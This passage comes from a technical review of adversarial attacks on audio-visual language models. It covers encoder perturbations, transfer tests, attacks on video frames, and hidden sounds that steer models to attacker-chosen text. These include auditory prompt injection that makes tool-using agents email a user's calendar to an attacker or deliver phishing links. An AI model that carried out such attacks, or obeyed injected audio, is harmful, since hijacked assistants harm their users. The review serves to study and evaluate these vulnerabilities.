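The encoder result makes nonsense somewhat more likely. That objective never uses the correct answer, so it is hard to see how it would lead the model away from the right option in nearly nine cases out of ten. However, it might make the model less likely to choose the matching option, because it pushes the vectors away from those of the real sound. Under the same perturbation, the model also still wrote acceptable descriptions for 43% of the AVSD clips it had described correctly before, so the sound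 doesn't disable the language model altogether.

The preprint doesn't test silence, which would show how well the model answers from pictures alone, or random noise of equal strength, which would show whether the optimisation matters. The failed answer-probability run can partly substitute for a noise test. It is by far the loudest perturbation in the table and made Whisper's transcripts almost worthless, yet VideoLLaMA 2 kept about 90% of its correct answers. If the distortion and success figures come from the same run, loudness doesn't explain why the encoder attack works. It would also mean that the model can answer most AVQA questions without a clear soundtrack, and that the successful attacks do more harm than depriving it of sound would.

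### Whether the attack transfers

Transfer decides who can carry out such an attack, because few people have the weights of a commercial model. Hussain and colleagues report limited transfer in both versions. In the preprint, they made one perturbation on each model with the answer-probability objective and played it to all three. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Model under attack | Perturbation made on VideoLLaMA 2 | Perturbation made on Qwen 2.5 Omni | Perturbation made on Qwen 3 Omni |
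| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 10.27 | 1.97 | 1.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 4.61 | 5.10 | 3.80 |
| Qwen 3 Omni | 3.62 | 1.12 | 4.40 |

This test can't show much about transfer, because the perturbations hardly work on the models they were made for. Qwen 2.5 Omni changed 5.10% of its correct answers under its own perturbation and 4.61% under the one made for VideoLLaMA 2, a difference within sampling error for about 2,000 questions. Taken alone, these figures would suggest that a very weak attack transfers almost completely. A more informative test would use the perturbation that reached 93% on VideoLLaMA 2, or the encoder attack.

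For the encoder attack, the researchers compared the encoders' vectors for clean and altered sound, not the models' answers. The perturbation made on VideoLLaMA 2 lowered the similarity to 0.50 in that model's own encoder, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the vectors. For the other encoders, the preprint's text is hard to reconcile with its table, because some values in the text come from a row and one comes from a column. The table's rows must be the encoders under test, because they include PANN, a sound-tagging network on which nobody trained an attack. On this reading, the similarity under the same perturbation is 0.77 for Qwen 2.5 Omni, 0.96 for Qwen 3 Omni and 0.62 for PANN.

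That supports limited transfer to the Qwen encoders, with reservations. The perturbation made on Qwen 3 Omni changed the output of VideoLLaMA 2's encoder more than that of its own, lowering similarity to 0.70 compared with 0.93. Similarities are also hard to compare between encoders, since some may give similar vectors even to unrelated sounds. And the preprint doesn't give the similarity for plain noise.

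The Whisper results suggest that the encoder attack can transfer. The encoder perturbation from VideoLLaMA 2 raised Whisper's word error rate by 96 points, although Whisper has a different encoder. Hussain and colleagues explain Whisper's errors by the amount of distortion, but this doesn't fit the table above well. The perturbation that lowers attention to video has nearly the same SI-SNR as the encoder perturbation but added only 10 points. The combined perturbation distorts the sound more and added 49. The encoder perturbation may lie at the frequencies of speech, or it may exploit something the encoders share. Both Qwen models use Whisper-style encoders, so an obvious next test would be to play them this perturbation and count their wrong answers. Until someone does this, "limited transfer" is a reasonable guess for the encoder attack and nearly untested for the strongest answer-probability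 attacks.

### A universal attack with a chosen transcript

Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, also attacked the encoder with one sound for all recordings, but they aimed for a particular output. Their target was Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model with a Whisper encoder. They synthesised a spoken command, such as "Unlock the door", and computed the encoder's vectors for it. Then they searched for a perturbation that would make any recording produce nearly the same vectors:

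$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 0.02} \; \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \frac{1}{L} \sum_{t=1}^{L} \Big( 1 - \cos\big(h_t(x+\delta),\, h_t(x_{\text{target}})\big) \Big) \right]$$

Here $h_t$ is the encoder's vector for the $t$-th of $L$ short stretches of sound, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over training recordings. This formula moves each vector toward the command, whereas Hussain and colleagues move the vectors away from the original. The budget is 0.02, one-fifteenth of the smallest budget in their study.

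Ziv and colleagues trained on audiobook recordings and tested 1,000 clips from each of three other sets: harder audiobook recordings, telephone-style speech in American, British and Australian accents, and single spoken words about a second long. They counted a success only when the model's transcript matched the command exactly, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Averaged over the three sets, "Unlock the door" succeeded 92.6% of the time and "I will delete your data" 91.5%. The wake phrase "Hey Qwen" succeeded 72.8% of the time on average and only 61.0% on the single-word clips, even though they also accepted spellings such as "Quinn".

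These numbers are easier to interpret than an untargeted success rate because they count only exact matches. A transcript with a warning or an expression of doubt would not have matched, so in each success the model gave only the attacker's words. But the test measures transcription. The model was not connected to a door, and writing down "unlock the door" doesn't necessarily mean it accepted the phrase as an order.

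The researchers also tested five samples of random noise under the same limit on perturbation size, and none produced a target phrase. This rules out coincidence, which was already unlikely for an exact phrase. Reporting how often the noise caused any transcription error would have been more useful. They reported no listening test and based their claim that the perturbation is imperceptible on its low power in a spectrogram.

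"Transfer" in this study means success on new speakers and datasets. Ziv and colleagues argue that the attack is dangerous because many products share open encoders, but they tested only one model. Their study does not show whether the perturbation would still work after a developer retrains the encoder, as VideoLLaMA 2's developers did with BEATs.

### Why the audio encoder is a weak point

The language model has no access to the waveform, only to the encoder's output. If the encoder turns a guitar recording into vectors that usually represent a spoken command, no later component can check them against the original audio. In a video, the images may contradict the sound, but an audio-language model receives no images.

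The encoder is also convenient to attack. The attack's objective stays the same whatever the user asks, which suits a universal perturbation, and the gradient passes through less of the model. Ziv and colleagues found that 1,000 steps took 2 minutes and 7.8 gigabytes of memory when attacking the encoder alone, compared with about 7.5 minutes and 15.5 gigabytes when sending the gradient through the whole model. They compared only time and memory and did not report how often the full-model attack succeeded. Jain and colleagues list the fragility of such vector representations among the weaknesses that attacks on multimodal models repeatedly exploit.

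Every attack on the soundtrack passes through the encoder, whatever the attacker's objective, so an attack's success doesn't show that the encoder is at fault. The fault could equally lie with a language model that accepts whatever vectors it receives. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the attack on the same language model with different encoders. The Qwen 3 Omni encoder's output changed little even under a perturbation made for it, which suggests that encoders may differ considerably, though a poor search could also explain the result.

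### Whether intact video protects

In an early test on a simpler system, seeing the instrument did not protect a model from an attack on the sound. Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, trained a network to name the instrument in a video clip and tested it on 104 clips. The network has one branch for sound, one for a video frame, and a final layer that combines their outputs. It was right on 88.46% of the clean clips, compared with 81.73% for a version with only the visual branch. Attacking the soundtrack with projected gradient descent cut the combined network's accuracy to 13.46%. The visual version would still have scored 81.73%, because it ignores the sound.

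This can happen because the final layer adds a contribution from each branch. Suppose the picture contributes +3 in favour of "guitar" over "violin" and the clean sound contributes +1. If the attacker can push the sound's contribution to −4, the total is −1 and the network answers "violin", even though the picture's contribution hasn't changed. On a larger set of 27 kinds of human activity, the same attack reduced accuracy from 72.42% to 6.22%, compared with 66.08% for vision alone.

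Language models combine sound and pictures through attention, but the AVQA results of Hussain and colleagues show a similar failure. Their combined attack raised the average attention score of the audio tokens from 9.0 to 29.2, while that of the video tokens fell from 15.5 to 13.3. Such a rise in the audio scores can leave the video with little attention weight even though its own scores hardly change.

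Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, tested newer models, including Google's Gemini, with a cruder manipulation. They left the video intact and mixed in a synthetic voice, repeated over the whole clip, that names a wrong answer. This involves no gradient or optimised signal, so it says nothing direct about adversarial perturbations. It does show how much a model relies on pictures when the sound contradicts them. MMA-Bench asks separately about what is visible and what is audible, and WorldSense has multiple-choice questions about whole videos. Accuracy changed as follows, in percent:

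| Model | MMA-Bench, visible | MMA-Bench, audible | WorldSense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.68 → 63.83 | 46.60 → 34.46 | 48.71 → 24.10 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.88 → 86.93 | 57.39 → 47.39 | 55.72 → 24.87 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.25 → 96.49 | 94.96 → 84.27 | 69.27 → 37.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 97.11 → 96.96 | 94.98 → 92.71 | 67.13 → 51.74 |

The two Gemini models are almost unaffected on questions about something visible, but Qwen2.5-Omni loses nearly 13 points, even though it could ignore the soundtrack. On WorldSense, accuracy falls sharply for all four models. This may be partly because of the wording, since the voice on MMA-Bench describes an object, while the voice on WorldSense says "The answer is" and reads out one of the options.

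The meaning of the words matters more than the presence of extra sound. In a separate comparison on WorldSense, random noise and unrelated speech changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni and a smaller Gemini model by less than one point. PandaGPT, an older model, also lost almost no accuracy on WorldSense when the voice named a wrong answer, but Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute this to its poor speech recognition. The size of an accuracy drop alone doesn't show whether a model is robust to misleading sound because it weighs the evidence well or because it barely recognizes speech.

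Intact video therefore seems to help against meaningless noise and, in the strongest models, against false spoken claims about what is on screen. No one knows whether it would help those models against an optimised perturbation, because the published white-box attacks need a model's weights, and Google doesn't release theirs.

Chen and Ghadiyaram didn't count how often a model declined to answer, but their results give an upper limit. They report the share of answers that were correct and the share that matched the wrong answer in the added speech. The remainder includes every other response, such as "I can't tell". For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on WorldSense, the remainder fell from 22.8% with clean sound to 16.1% with the misleading voice. For Qwen3-Omni, it fell from 29.9% to 13.7%.

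## Perturbed images and video frames

An attacker can also alter the pictures instead of the soundtrack. The method is still projected gradient descent, but there are far more values to change: eight frames of 336 by 336 pixels in three colours hold about 2.7 million, compared with 160,000 in ten seconds of sound. Small changes that all push the same way add up, so altering pictures should let an attacker do more damage with a smaller perturbation budget. But the perturbation must still work after the video model skips most frames and, often, blends the rest.

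### What a budget of 8/255 allows

Image files usually store each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each number by at most 8. A pixel of (120, 80, 200) may become (128, 72, 208) but not (130, 80, 200).

This limit is much tighter than the ones Hussain and colleagues used for sound. Suppose the values in a frame typically differ from their average by 60, an invented but ordinary figure. Even if the attacker changes every value by the full eight levels, the picture has $60^2/8^2 \approx 56$ times the energy of the change, a signal-to-noise ratio of 17.5 dB. By contrast, the encoder perturbation for VideoLLaMA 2 had more energy than the music. People may still notice the change to a frame, since eight levels of speckle are easier to see in a clear sky than in gravel.

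Perturbation budgets differ between studies. Two of the main attacks on video models use 16/255, which allows four times the energy of 8/255, while *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) concerns targeted attacks on vision-language models at 4/255 or less. An attacker can also change a few pixels by any amount. Jain and colleagues include this option in their definition as a budget that limits how many values change, rather than how much each one changes. The result is a patch, like a sticker on the picture, that people can usually see.

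### How badly a standard image model fails

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked LLaVA-1.5, which joins a CLIP image encoder to a seven-billion-parameter language model. The encoder works at the same resolution as VideoLLaMA 2's. They had white-box access, used 500 still images from each dataset, and ran 100 steps per image in the basic attack. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The other rows show accuracy in percent.

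| Test | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Captions, COCO (CIDEr) | 121.30 | 12.86 | 6.34 | 1.63 |
| Questions, VQAv2 | 75.46 | 28.40 | 26.34 | 0 |
| Questions about text in images, TextVQA | 42.86 | 6.20 | 6.52 | 0 |
| Average of four question sets | 54.55 | 14.04 | 12.48 | 0 |

The ensemble attack tries several reference answers in turn, sets aside the images it has already succeeded on, and reruns on the rest at higher numerical precision. The zeros therefore apply to an attacker who can check the result and try again.

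Halving the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 4/255 hardly protects the model. On TextVQA, the basic attack did slightly more damage at the smaller budget. As in the sound experiments by Hussain and colleagues, the search must have missed better solutions at the larger budget, so the basic attack understates how vulnerable the model is.

Malik and colleagues also tried to make the model produce captions of their choice. They ran 10,000 steps on each of 25 images with three target captions per image, and nearly all of these 75 attempts succeeded. A different aim is to make the output break down. *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) describes an image perturbation that maximises the entropy of the model's next token,

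$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, so this attack flattens the probabilities, whereas an attack on the correct answer can leave the model confident in a wrong one.

Malik and colleagues warned LLaVA in the prompt that the image might be adversarially perturbed, or that it certainly was. Under the ensemble attack, the warnings improved captions only marginally. The researchers measured how well the captions matched the reference captions, so the test doesn't show whether the warnings made the model more likely to report that something was wrong.

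### How much of the fault lies with the encoder

No audio study had separated the effect of a fragile encoder from that of a language model that accepts any input. Malik and colleagues come close to doing so for images. They connected different encoders to the same base language model and trained each combination in the same way. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the COCO caption score was 6.34 with standard CLIP and 80.96 with an encoder of the same size that had been trained on perturbed images. Their scores on clean images were almost equal, at 121.30 and 120.31.

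So most of the vulnerability to this attack comes from the encoder, at least for captions. The encoder wasn't the only difference between the models, because the researchers fine-tuned the language model separately for each encoder, but they didn't train it to resist attacks.

They also compared the vectors that reach the language model. With standard CLIP, the vectors for clean and perturbed images had an average cosine similarity of 0.53. This is close to the 0.50 that Hussain and colleagues measured for sound in VideoLLaMA 2, even though the image attack targeted the answer rather than the encoder's output.

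### Most frames never reach the model

A 60-second clip at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames. A model that samples 16 evenly spaced frames uses one every 3.75 seconds, or 0.89% of the total.

An attacker who knows which 16 frames the model will use needs to alter only those to perturb every frame it receives. The altered frames appear on screen for about half a second in total, so a person who pauses the video at a random moment will almost certainly land on an unaltered one.

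Without that knowledge, a sparse attack usually misses. If the attacker alters 16 frames at random, the probability that the model samples none of them is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{15} \frac{1784-i}{1800-i} \approx 0.87.$$

An attacker needs to know which frames the model samples as well as how many. One who perturbs only the first frame of each interval will miss all 16 sampled frames if the model takes the middle one. Perturbing the whole video avoids this problem, but it takes more computation and gives viewers more to notice.

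Sparse sampling also permits a manipulation that needs no optimisation. Someone could replace more than three and a half seconds of footage between two sampled frames, and the model could not detect the change because it never receives the altered frames.

Blending the sampled frames weakens some attacks as well. Suppose a model averages the vectors from 16 frames. If the attacker shifts one of them by a distance $d$, the average moves by $d/16$. Shifting all 16 in the same direction moves it by the full $d$, while shifting them in unrelated directions typically moves it by about $d/4$. A consistent perturbation may also be harder to see, since a pattern that changes with every frame can flicker, even with a cap on how much each pixel changes.

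### Attacks made for video language models

The survey by Wen and colleagues lists two adversarial attacks on video language models. The older one, *FMM-Attack* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024), uses white-box access to two early models, Video-ChatGPT and VideoChat. It pushes the vectors from the video encoder and those in the last layer of the language model away from their clean values. The "multi-modal" in the attack's full name refers to these two sets of vectors, not to sound.

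To favour changes in few frames, the researchers add a penalty for the size of the perturbation,

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert_{2,1} = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert\Delta_i\rVert_2,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change to frame $i$. A change of size 4 in a single frame costs 4. Spreading the same energy over 16 frames gives each a change of size 1, which costs 16. They can also restrict the attack to the frames with the most motion. Each run took 1,000 steps with a budget of 16/255.

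The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4, acting as a judge, accepted as correct.

| Model and dataset | Clean video | Random noise | Black video | FMM-Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video-ChatGPT, ActivityNet | 33 | 33 | 17 | 13 |
| Video-ChatGPT, MSVD-QA | 60 | 60 | 40 | 34 |
| VideoChat, ActivityNet | 28 | 34 | 10 | 6 |
| VideoChat, MSVD-QA | 68 | 54 | 26 | 12 |

The black video is a useful control, and Hussain and colleagues' study of sound has no equivalent. Scores were lower for perturbed videos than for black ones in all four rows, so the attack seems to do more than hide the pictures. But some of these gaps are small. The MSVD-QA figures are all even percentages, which suggests a test of about 50 questions. In a test of that size, the difference between 40% and 34% would be three answers.

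These results come from perturbing every frame, although Li and colleagues advertise success with fewer than 20% of them. When they altered 20% of the frames, GPT-4's average rating of Video-ChatGPT's answers fell from 2.10 to 1.54 out of 5. Altering every frame lowered it to 0.88. Picking the frames with the most motion was hardly more effective than picking them at random, which gave 1.58.

Some of the successful attacks would have been obvious to a user. Video-ChatGPT sometimes produced strings such as "666666", and VideoChat sometimes began its reply with "It's not clear...". Li and colleagues count both as successful attacks. They plot how often the output was garbled but don't report how often replies expressed doubt, so their results can't show how often the model declined to answer.

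The second attack in the survey works without access to the target model. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, computed perturbations on an image model, BLIP-2, and tested them on four video models. The attack lowers the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed vectors at the image encoder and at the adapter that follows it. It also pushes the perturbed vectors away from a caption built from the question and its correct answer, such as "The man is eating." The perturbation budget was 16/255.

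Because they don't know which frames a model will sample, they compute perturbations for 30% of the frames and copy each one onto the frames that follow, until the next computed one. In the 60-second example, this means 540 computed perturbations, each covering three or four frames. A model that samples 16 frames then receives 16 altered ones, instead of about five on average without copying. Copying raised the average success rate on MSVD-QA from 32.65% to 57.98%, and simple copies worked better than versions that followed the motion in the scene.

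| Video model | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, attacked (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat-UniVi | 60.89 | 34.72 | 48.39 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 48.95 | 29.33 | 45.54 |
| VideoChat | 60.24 | 26.08 | 63.09 |
| Video-LLaMA | 53.81 | 17.07 | 74.91 |

On a second dataset, MSRVTT-QA, the four success rates average 60.76%, although the paper's abstract says 58.26%.

Huang and colleagues also computed perturbations on the video models. These changed 52% to 69% of the correct answers on the model they came from, but only 5% to 25% on the other three, so perturbations from an image model transferred better than those from a video model. Shared design may be part of the reason, since the two most vulnerable targets, VideoChat and Video-LLaMA, both use the type of adapter found in BLIP-2. Knowing the questions helps the attacker less than one might expect. A version computed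 on the image model LLaVA without any captions still averaged 47.92%.

The lowest success rates in this study may not reflect the attack's effect. When the researchers ran FMM-Attack on Chat-UniVi and gave the resulting videos to LLaVA-NeXT-Video, the attack was counted as successful on 16.33% of the correct answers, yet accuracy rose from 48.95% to 50.38%. As on Music-AVQA, answers change in both directions, so the fall in accuracy is a more reliable measure. The attack from BLIP-2 lowered accuracy by between 20 and 37 percentage points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FMM-Attack, which ran for 50 steps here instead of its original 1,000.

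*VidDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent white-box attack that makes the model generate long, slow answers. The attack trains a universal patch of 96 by 96 pixels and places it in the same corner of every frame. On driving videos, Qwen3-VL-4B normally answered a yes-or-no question with 2 tokens in a fraction of a second. With the patch, it produced about 395 tokens and took over 15 seconds. The method's "refusal penalty" penalises the answers "Yes" and "No" and an immediate stop, so it doesn't measure abstention.

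Tang and colleagues found that small additive changes had no effect where the patch worked, but their conclusion that these models resist subtle pixel changes is too broad. They describe the additive variant as a change to the patch, so it apparently left the rest of the frame unchanged, and the attacks by Li and by Huang show that small changes across whole frames can do considerable harm.

The paper also reports that sampling fewer frames makes the patch more effective, with 371 tokens for 8 frames and 173 for 16. This would make sense if each frame counts for more when there are fewer of them. But the same 16-frame setting apparently gave 173, 395 and 487 tokens in different experiments in the paper, so the difference between 8 and 16 frames could be due to chance.

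None of these experiments shows how a model responds when it can also hear the clip. Tang and colleagues used models without audio input, and Li and colleagues gave theirs only frames and text. Video-LLaMA has an audio encoder, but Huang and colleagues describe only frames and questions as its input. If perturbed frames made a model see a guitar as a violin, hearing the guitar on the unaltered soundtrack might help it correct the mistake, or it might still follow the frames.

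### What still images can't settle about video

The figures from Malik and colleagues are the clearest measure of how fragile CLIP is. VideoLLaMA 2 uses a frozen CLIP encoder on every sampled frame, so a white-box attack on those frames would very likely have some effect. But no experiment described here shows a video language model falling to zero accuracy at 8/255, or producing an attacker's chosen caption nearly every time. The best evidence that weaknesses in image models carry over to video is the transfer results from BLIP-2, which came from attacks with twice that perturbation budget on models that are now old.

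Attacks that work on images may not work on video, for several reasons. VideoLLaMA 2 merges neighbouring picture vectors, and nobody has measured how much of a perturbation this removes. Video compression may matter more, because it tends to discard fine pixel patterns and a website is likely to recompress any clip an attacker uploads. Li and colleagues fed altered frames directly to the model and suggest that compression could weaken their attack. Tang and colleagues adapted two image attacks built for a different purpose, making models produce long outputs, and found little effect on video. On driving videos, Qwen3-VL-4B's answers grew from 2 tokens to only 2.4 and 5.2.

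### Misleading several channels at once

If one channel can correct another, an attacker would do better to alter both. Wen and colleagues list one adversarial attack on sound and pictures together, but it targets a ResNet, a conventional recognition network with no language model. The nearest test on language models is in *Watch, Listen, Understand, Mislead* by Mustakim, Islam and colleagues (2025). They call their attack "tri-modal", but they used misleading text and left the video and sound unaltered.

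Four people labeled each of 1,009 short YouTube videos as appropriate or inappropriate. Each model received five frames, a transcript and a written description of the sound, but not the audio itself. The prompt also contained false interpretations of the video's images, sound and meaning, which described offensive clips as harmless fun and harmless clips as disturbing. The model wrote an explanation, then chose a label based only on that explanation.

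The table shows the percentage of wrong labels for the five smaller models in the study.

| Model | Text about pictures | Text about sound | Text about meaning | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.08 | 84.00 | 80.47 | 90.79 |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 86.54 | 88.92 | 82.89 | 94.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 80.22 | 82.85 | 82.28 | 92.37 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.59 | 85.31 | 98.39 | 95.30 |
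| LLaVA 7B | 77.96 | 78.14 | 81.09 | 88.51 |

The combined text did better than the best single text by 5 to 10 points on four of these models, but worse on Gemma 3 4B. It also did better on all five larger models. Qwen2.5-VL 7B was the most resistant, with 77.03% of its labels wrong. The largest gain, on LLaVA 13B, is doubtful because the reported overall rate of 93.46% is lower than the rate for either of the two types of video it combines.

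The gain may come mostly from the extra text rather than from combining channels. Each text averages 600 to 700 characters, so the combined version contains about three times as much misleading material. A fair test would compare it with an equally long text about the pictures alone. Mustakim and colleagues also don't report how often the models chose the wrong label without any misleading text, and they count every wrong label as a success. The models would presumably have made some of these errors anyway, but with two possible labels, a rate near 90% is far above guessing and suggests that they mostly followed the text.

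A separate language model rated how confident the explanations sounded, with averages of 2.92 to 3.00 out of 3. These scores are weak evidence that the models failed to notice the manipulation, because the models had been prompted to give a definite explanation and be firm in their judgement. The final choice between two labels also left no room to abstain.

In an earlier version of the attack, the researchers made plainly false claims, such as that a visible object wasn't there. This version frequently failed. Models such as GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-VL often replied that the description didn't match the visual or audio input, though the researchers don't report how many replies did so. The attack worked better when the researchers then kept the facts and changed only their interpretation, for example by presenting laughter as mockery.

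## Hidden sound that steers a model to a chosen response

An attacker who wants any wrong answer to "What instrument is playing?" only has to make "guitar" less likely than something else. An attacker who wants a particular sentence has to get every token of it right. The probability of the sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, given the sound $x$ and the tokens before:

$$p(t_{1:n} \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid x, t_{1:i-1})$$

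If the sentence has ten tokens and the perturbation gives each of them a probability of 0.9, a model that samples tokens at random produces the whole sentence only 35% of the time. At 0.99 per token, this rises to 90%. The extra effort lets the attacker show a user a link or issue a command to software that the model controls.

### A third party who controls only the recording

Suppose a user finds a song online, uploads it and asks an assistant about it. Whoever posted the song could have altered the file, but can't know whether the user will ask for the title, the lyrics or the language. Chen and colleagues call an attack under these conditions auditory prompt injection. Prompt injection means planting an instruction in material that a model is supposed to treat as data. The same attack could happen in an online meeting, where each participant sends sound to everyone else's note-taking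 assistant, or with an agent that fetches recordings from web pages by itself.

A separate line of research studies attacks by users themselves, who play a model sound to bypass its safety training. These users choose the question and don't have to hide the sound, whereas a third party doesn't know what the question will be and has to deal with a listener who may become suspicious.

Chen and colleagues alter the song with an adversarial perturbation that makes the model start its reply with a sentence such as "OK, search for...". A language model generates each token from everything that precedes it, including its own output, so after writing that it will run a search, it tends to run one. The more obvious method, mixing a spoken command into the song, works only on models that obey spoken instructions, and the user may hear it.

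### Short noises with a fixed reply

Sadasivan and three co-authors, who presented their work at the EACL conference in March 2026, tried an easier case, in which the optimised sound is the entire input. With white-box access to Qwen2-Audio, they computed noises of two and four seconds, using budgets of 0.01 and 0.1. The target texts were "Hey Qwen", "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events" and "Hey Qwen, send money to X". The model produced the exact text in all ten runs for each of the twelve combinations of text, length and budget.

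The 100% was measured under favourable conditions, with no user speech or typed question alongside the noise. The ten runs of each noise differ only in the random sampling of tokens, so the figure seems to describe twelve noises rather than 120 independent attempts. No calendar or bank account was connected, and the researchers acknowledge that a real assistant might have a separate wake-word detector or ask for a password before sending money.

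They also built an untargeted attack, a noise that spoils the transcription of whatever the user says. Like the encoder attack by Hussain and colleagues, it pushes the encoder's vectors away from those of the clean recording. The researchers trained it on 100 clips of read speech and tested it on 2,000. Their main measure is perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probabilities to the tokens of its own transcript:

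$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_{1:i-1})\Big)$$

Perplexity averaged 1.16 on clean speech, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 per token. The last column of the table shows how often perplexity exceeded a threshold that only 1% of clean clips exceeded. The word error rate compares each transcript with the model's transcript of the clean clip.

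| Added sound | Word error rate | Average perplexity | Above the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise, 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.25 | 5.65% |
| Adversarial noise, 0.01 | 0.28 | 1.81 | 15.45% |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 0.21 | 1.35 | 17.15% |
| Adversarial noise, 0.1 | 0.55 | 10.26 | 62.75% |

At the larger budget, optimisation clearly matters. At the smaller one, the transcripts were only slightly worse than with random noise.

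Sadasivan and co-authors count an attack as successful when perplexity passes the threshold. This definition is odd because it counts a wrong transcript as a failed attack if the model produces it with confidence. It also limits the successes to cases where the error was detectable from the model's probabilities. Software with access to those probabilities could have flagged 63% of the attacked clips and only 1% of the clean ones, although it would also have flagged 17% of the clips with random noise. A user who reads only the transcript gets no such signal. In one example, "A man on the well" became "Easier said than done." None of the eight attacked transcripts printed by the researchers includes any expression of doubt, although a few are garbled enough to look wrong.

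### Playing the sound through the air

A perturbation that works when the audio file is fed directly to a model can fail when the file is played aloud, because the loudspeaker, room and microphone all alter the waveform. Attacks on speech recognisers faced this problem before attacks on language models did. According to *How voice assistants follow inaudible commands*, from the Horst Görtz Institute for IT Security, the institute's researchers reported hidden commands for the recogniser Kaldi in September 2018 that worked only when the file was fed in directly. A later version worked through loudspeakers.

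The usual way to make a hidden sound survive playback and recording is to simulate the damage during optimisation, so that only changes that survive it accumulate. Sadasivan and co-authors shifted the adversarial noise in time, added random noise to it and deleted random frequency bands. They then played the result on an HP Chromebook, recorded it with an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to Qwen2-Audio. The model never produced the target text when they simulated no damage, used time shifts alone, or combined shifts with added noise. The success rate was 70% with shifts and deleted bands, and 100% with all three.

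These percentages come from ten outputs per setting, with one loudspeaker and one phone. The researchers don't give the distance between the two devices, so it's hard to say whether the attack would work across a café.

For the untargeted attack, they recorded 25 speech clips with the noise playing nearby and generated four transcripts from each. Average perplexity was 1.0 without noise, 3.0 with random noise and 14.1 with the adversarial noise. They then changed the model's system instruction, the standing text that sets out its role, to tell it to ignore background noise. Perplexity under attack fell only to 12.0, and the targeted noise still produced "Hey Qwen" every time. The researchers describe this as transfer, but they used the same model throughout, so their experiments don't show whether a noise made for Qwen2-Audio affects any other model.

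*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) studies speech recognisers, not language models. The researchers played clean and adversarial recordings through a loudspeaker at a fixed volume and recorded them again with smartphones facing it. The word error rate was 7.45% for the clean recordings and 78.23% for the adversarial ones, so playback alone caused few of the errors. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) varies the position of the sound source, using spoken instructions that overlap with the user's speech. Some attacks still succeeded around half the time on some models when the sound arrived at 90 degrees to the microphone. People nearby could presumably hear such an instruction, at least if they were paying attention.

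### AudioHijack: one recording, many possible questions

Chen and colleagues tested their method, AudioHijack, on 13 audio-language models whose weights they could access. For models that convert audio into discrete tokens, which block gradients, AudioHijack uses a soft choice of codebook entries so that gradients can pass through. Two other techniques address the attacker's not knowing what the user will ask and the risk that a listener will become suspicious of the sound.

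The researchers don't know what the user will ask, so they optimise each recording against many typical requests, both typed and spoken. They also optimise the perturbation to draw the model's attention toward the recording and away from the user's request. On Voxtral-Mini, an open model from Mistral AI, perturbations computed for a single pair of requests succeeded on 18% to 65% of unseen requests, depending on the misbehaviour. Using many requests kept success above 77%, and adding the attention objective raised it by up to another 14 percentage points.

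To avoid suspicion, AudioHijack filters the recording so that the change resembles room echo instead of adding hiss, following the earlier attack AdvReverb. The evidence that people wouldn't notice is weaker than the word "imperceptible" in the title suggests. The signal-to-noise ratio was between 28.6 and 30.1 dB, meaning the signal had more than 700 times the energy of the change. But Chen and colleagues compared the altered recording with an echoing copy of the original, so this figure leaves out the echo, which listeners might well hear. The study had no human subjects, so it doesn't show whether people could tell the altered recording from the original.

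The researchers defined six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming to hear nothing ("auditory blindness"), refusing ordinary requests ("prompt refusal"), spreading false claims, delivering phishing links, adopting a new persona, and misusing tools. For the first five, they wrote ten target replies and tested each on every model with 100 requests not used in the optimisation, for a total of 13,000 trials. On average, 89% to 95% of the replies contained the exact target text, depending on the misbehaviour. Three language models used as judges found the intended behaviour in 84% to 94% of the replies.

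Only three of the 13 models could call tools, so only those three could be tested for tool misuse. Chen and colleagues gave them functions for searching the web, downloading files, listing calendar entries and sending email. The paper's abstract reports average success rates of 79% to 96%, and both the highest and lowest come from these tests. The attack succeeded 96% of the time at triggering an unwanted web search, and 79% of the time at making the model read the calendar and then email its contents to the attacker.

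Voxtral-Mini lowered that last average, with an attack success rate of 59%. It often asked the user to confirm before sending the email, which gives the user a chance to stop the attack whether or not the model detected anything unusual. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes stated the attacker's false claim and then corrected it. They evidently knew enough to reject the claim, but the correction doesn't show that they traced the error to the recording.

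SpeechGPT was the exception among the 13. Its replies contained the exact target text in 23% to 57% of trials, and the judges found the intended behaviour in only 15% to 42%.

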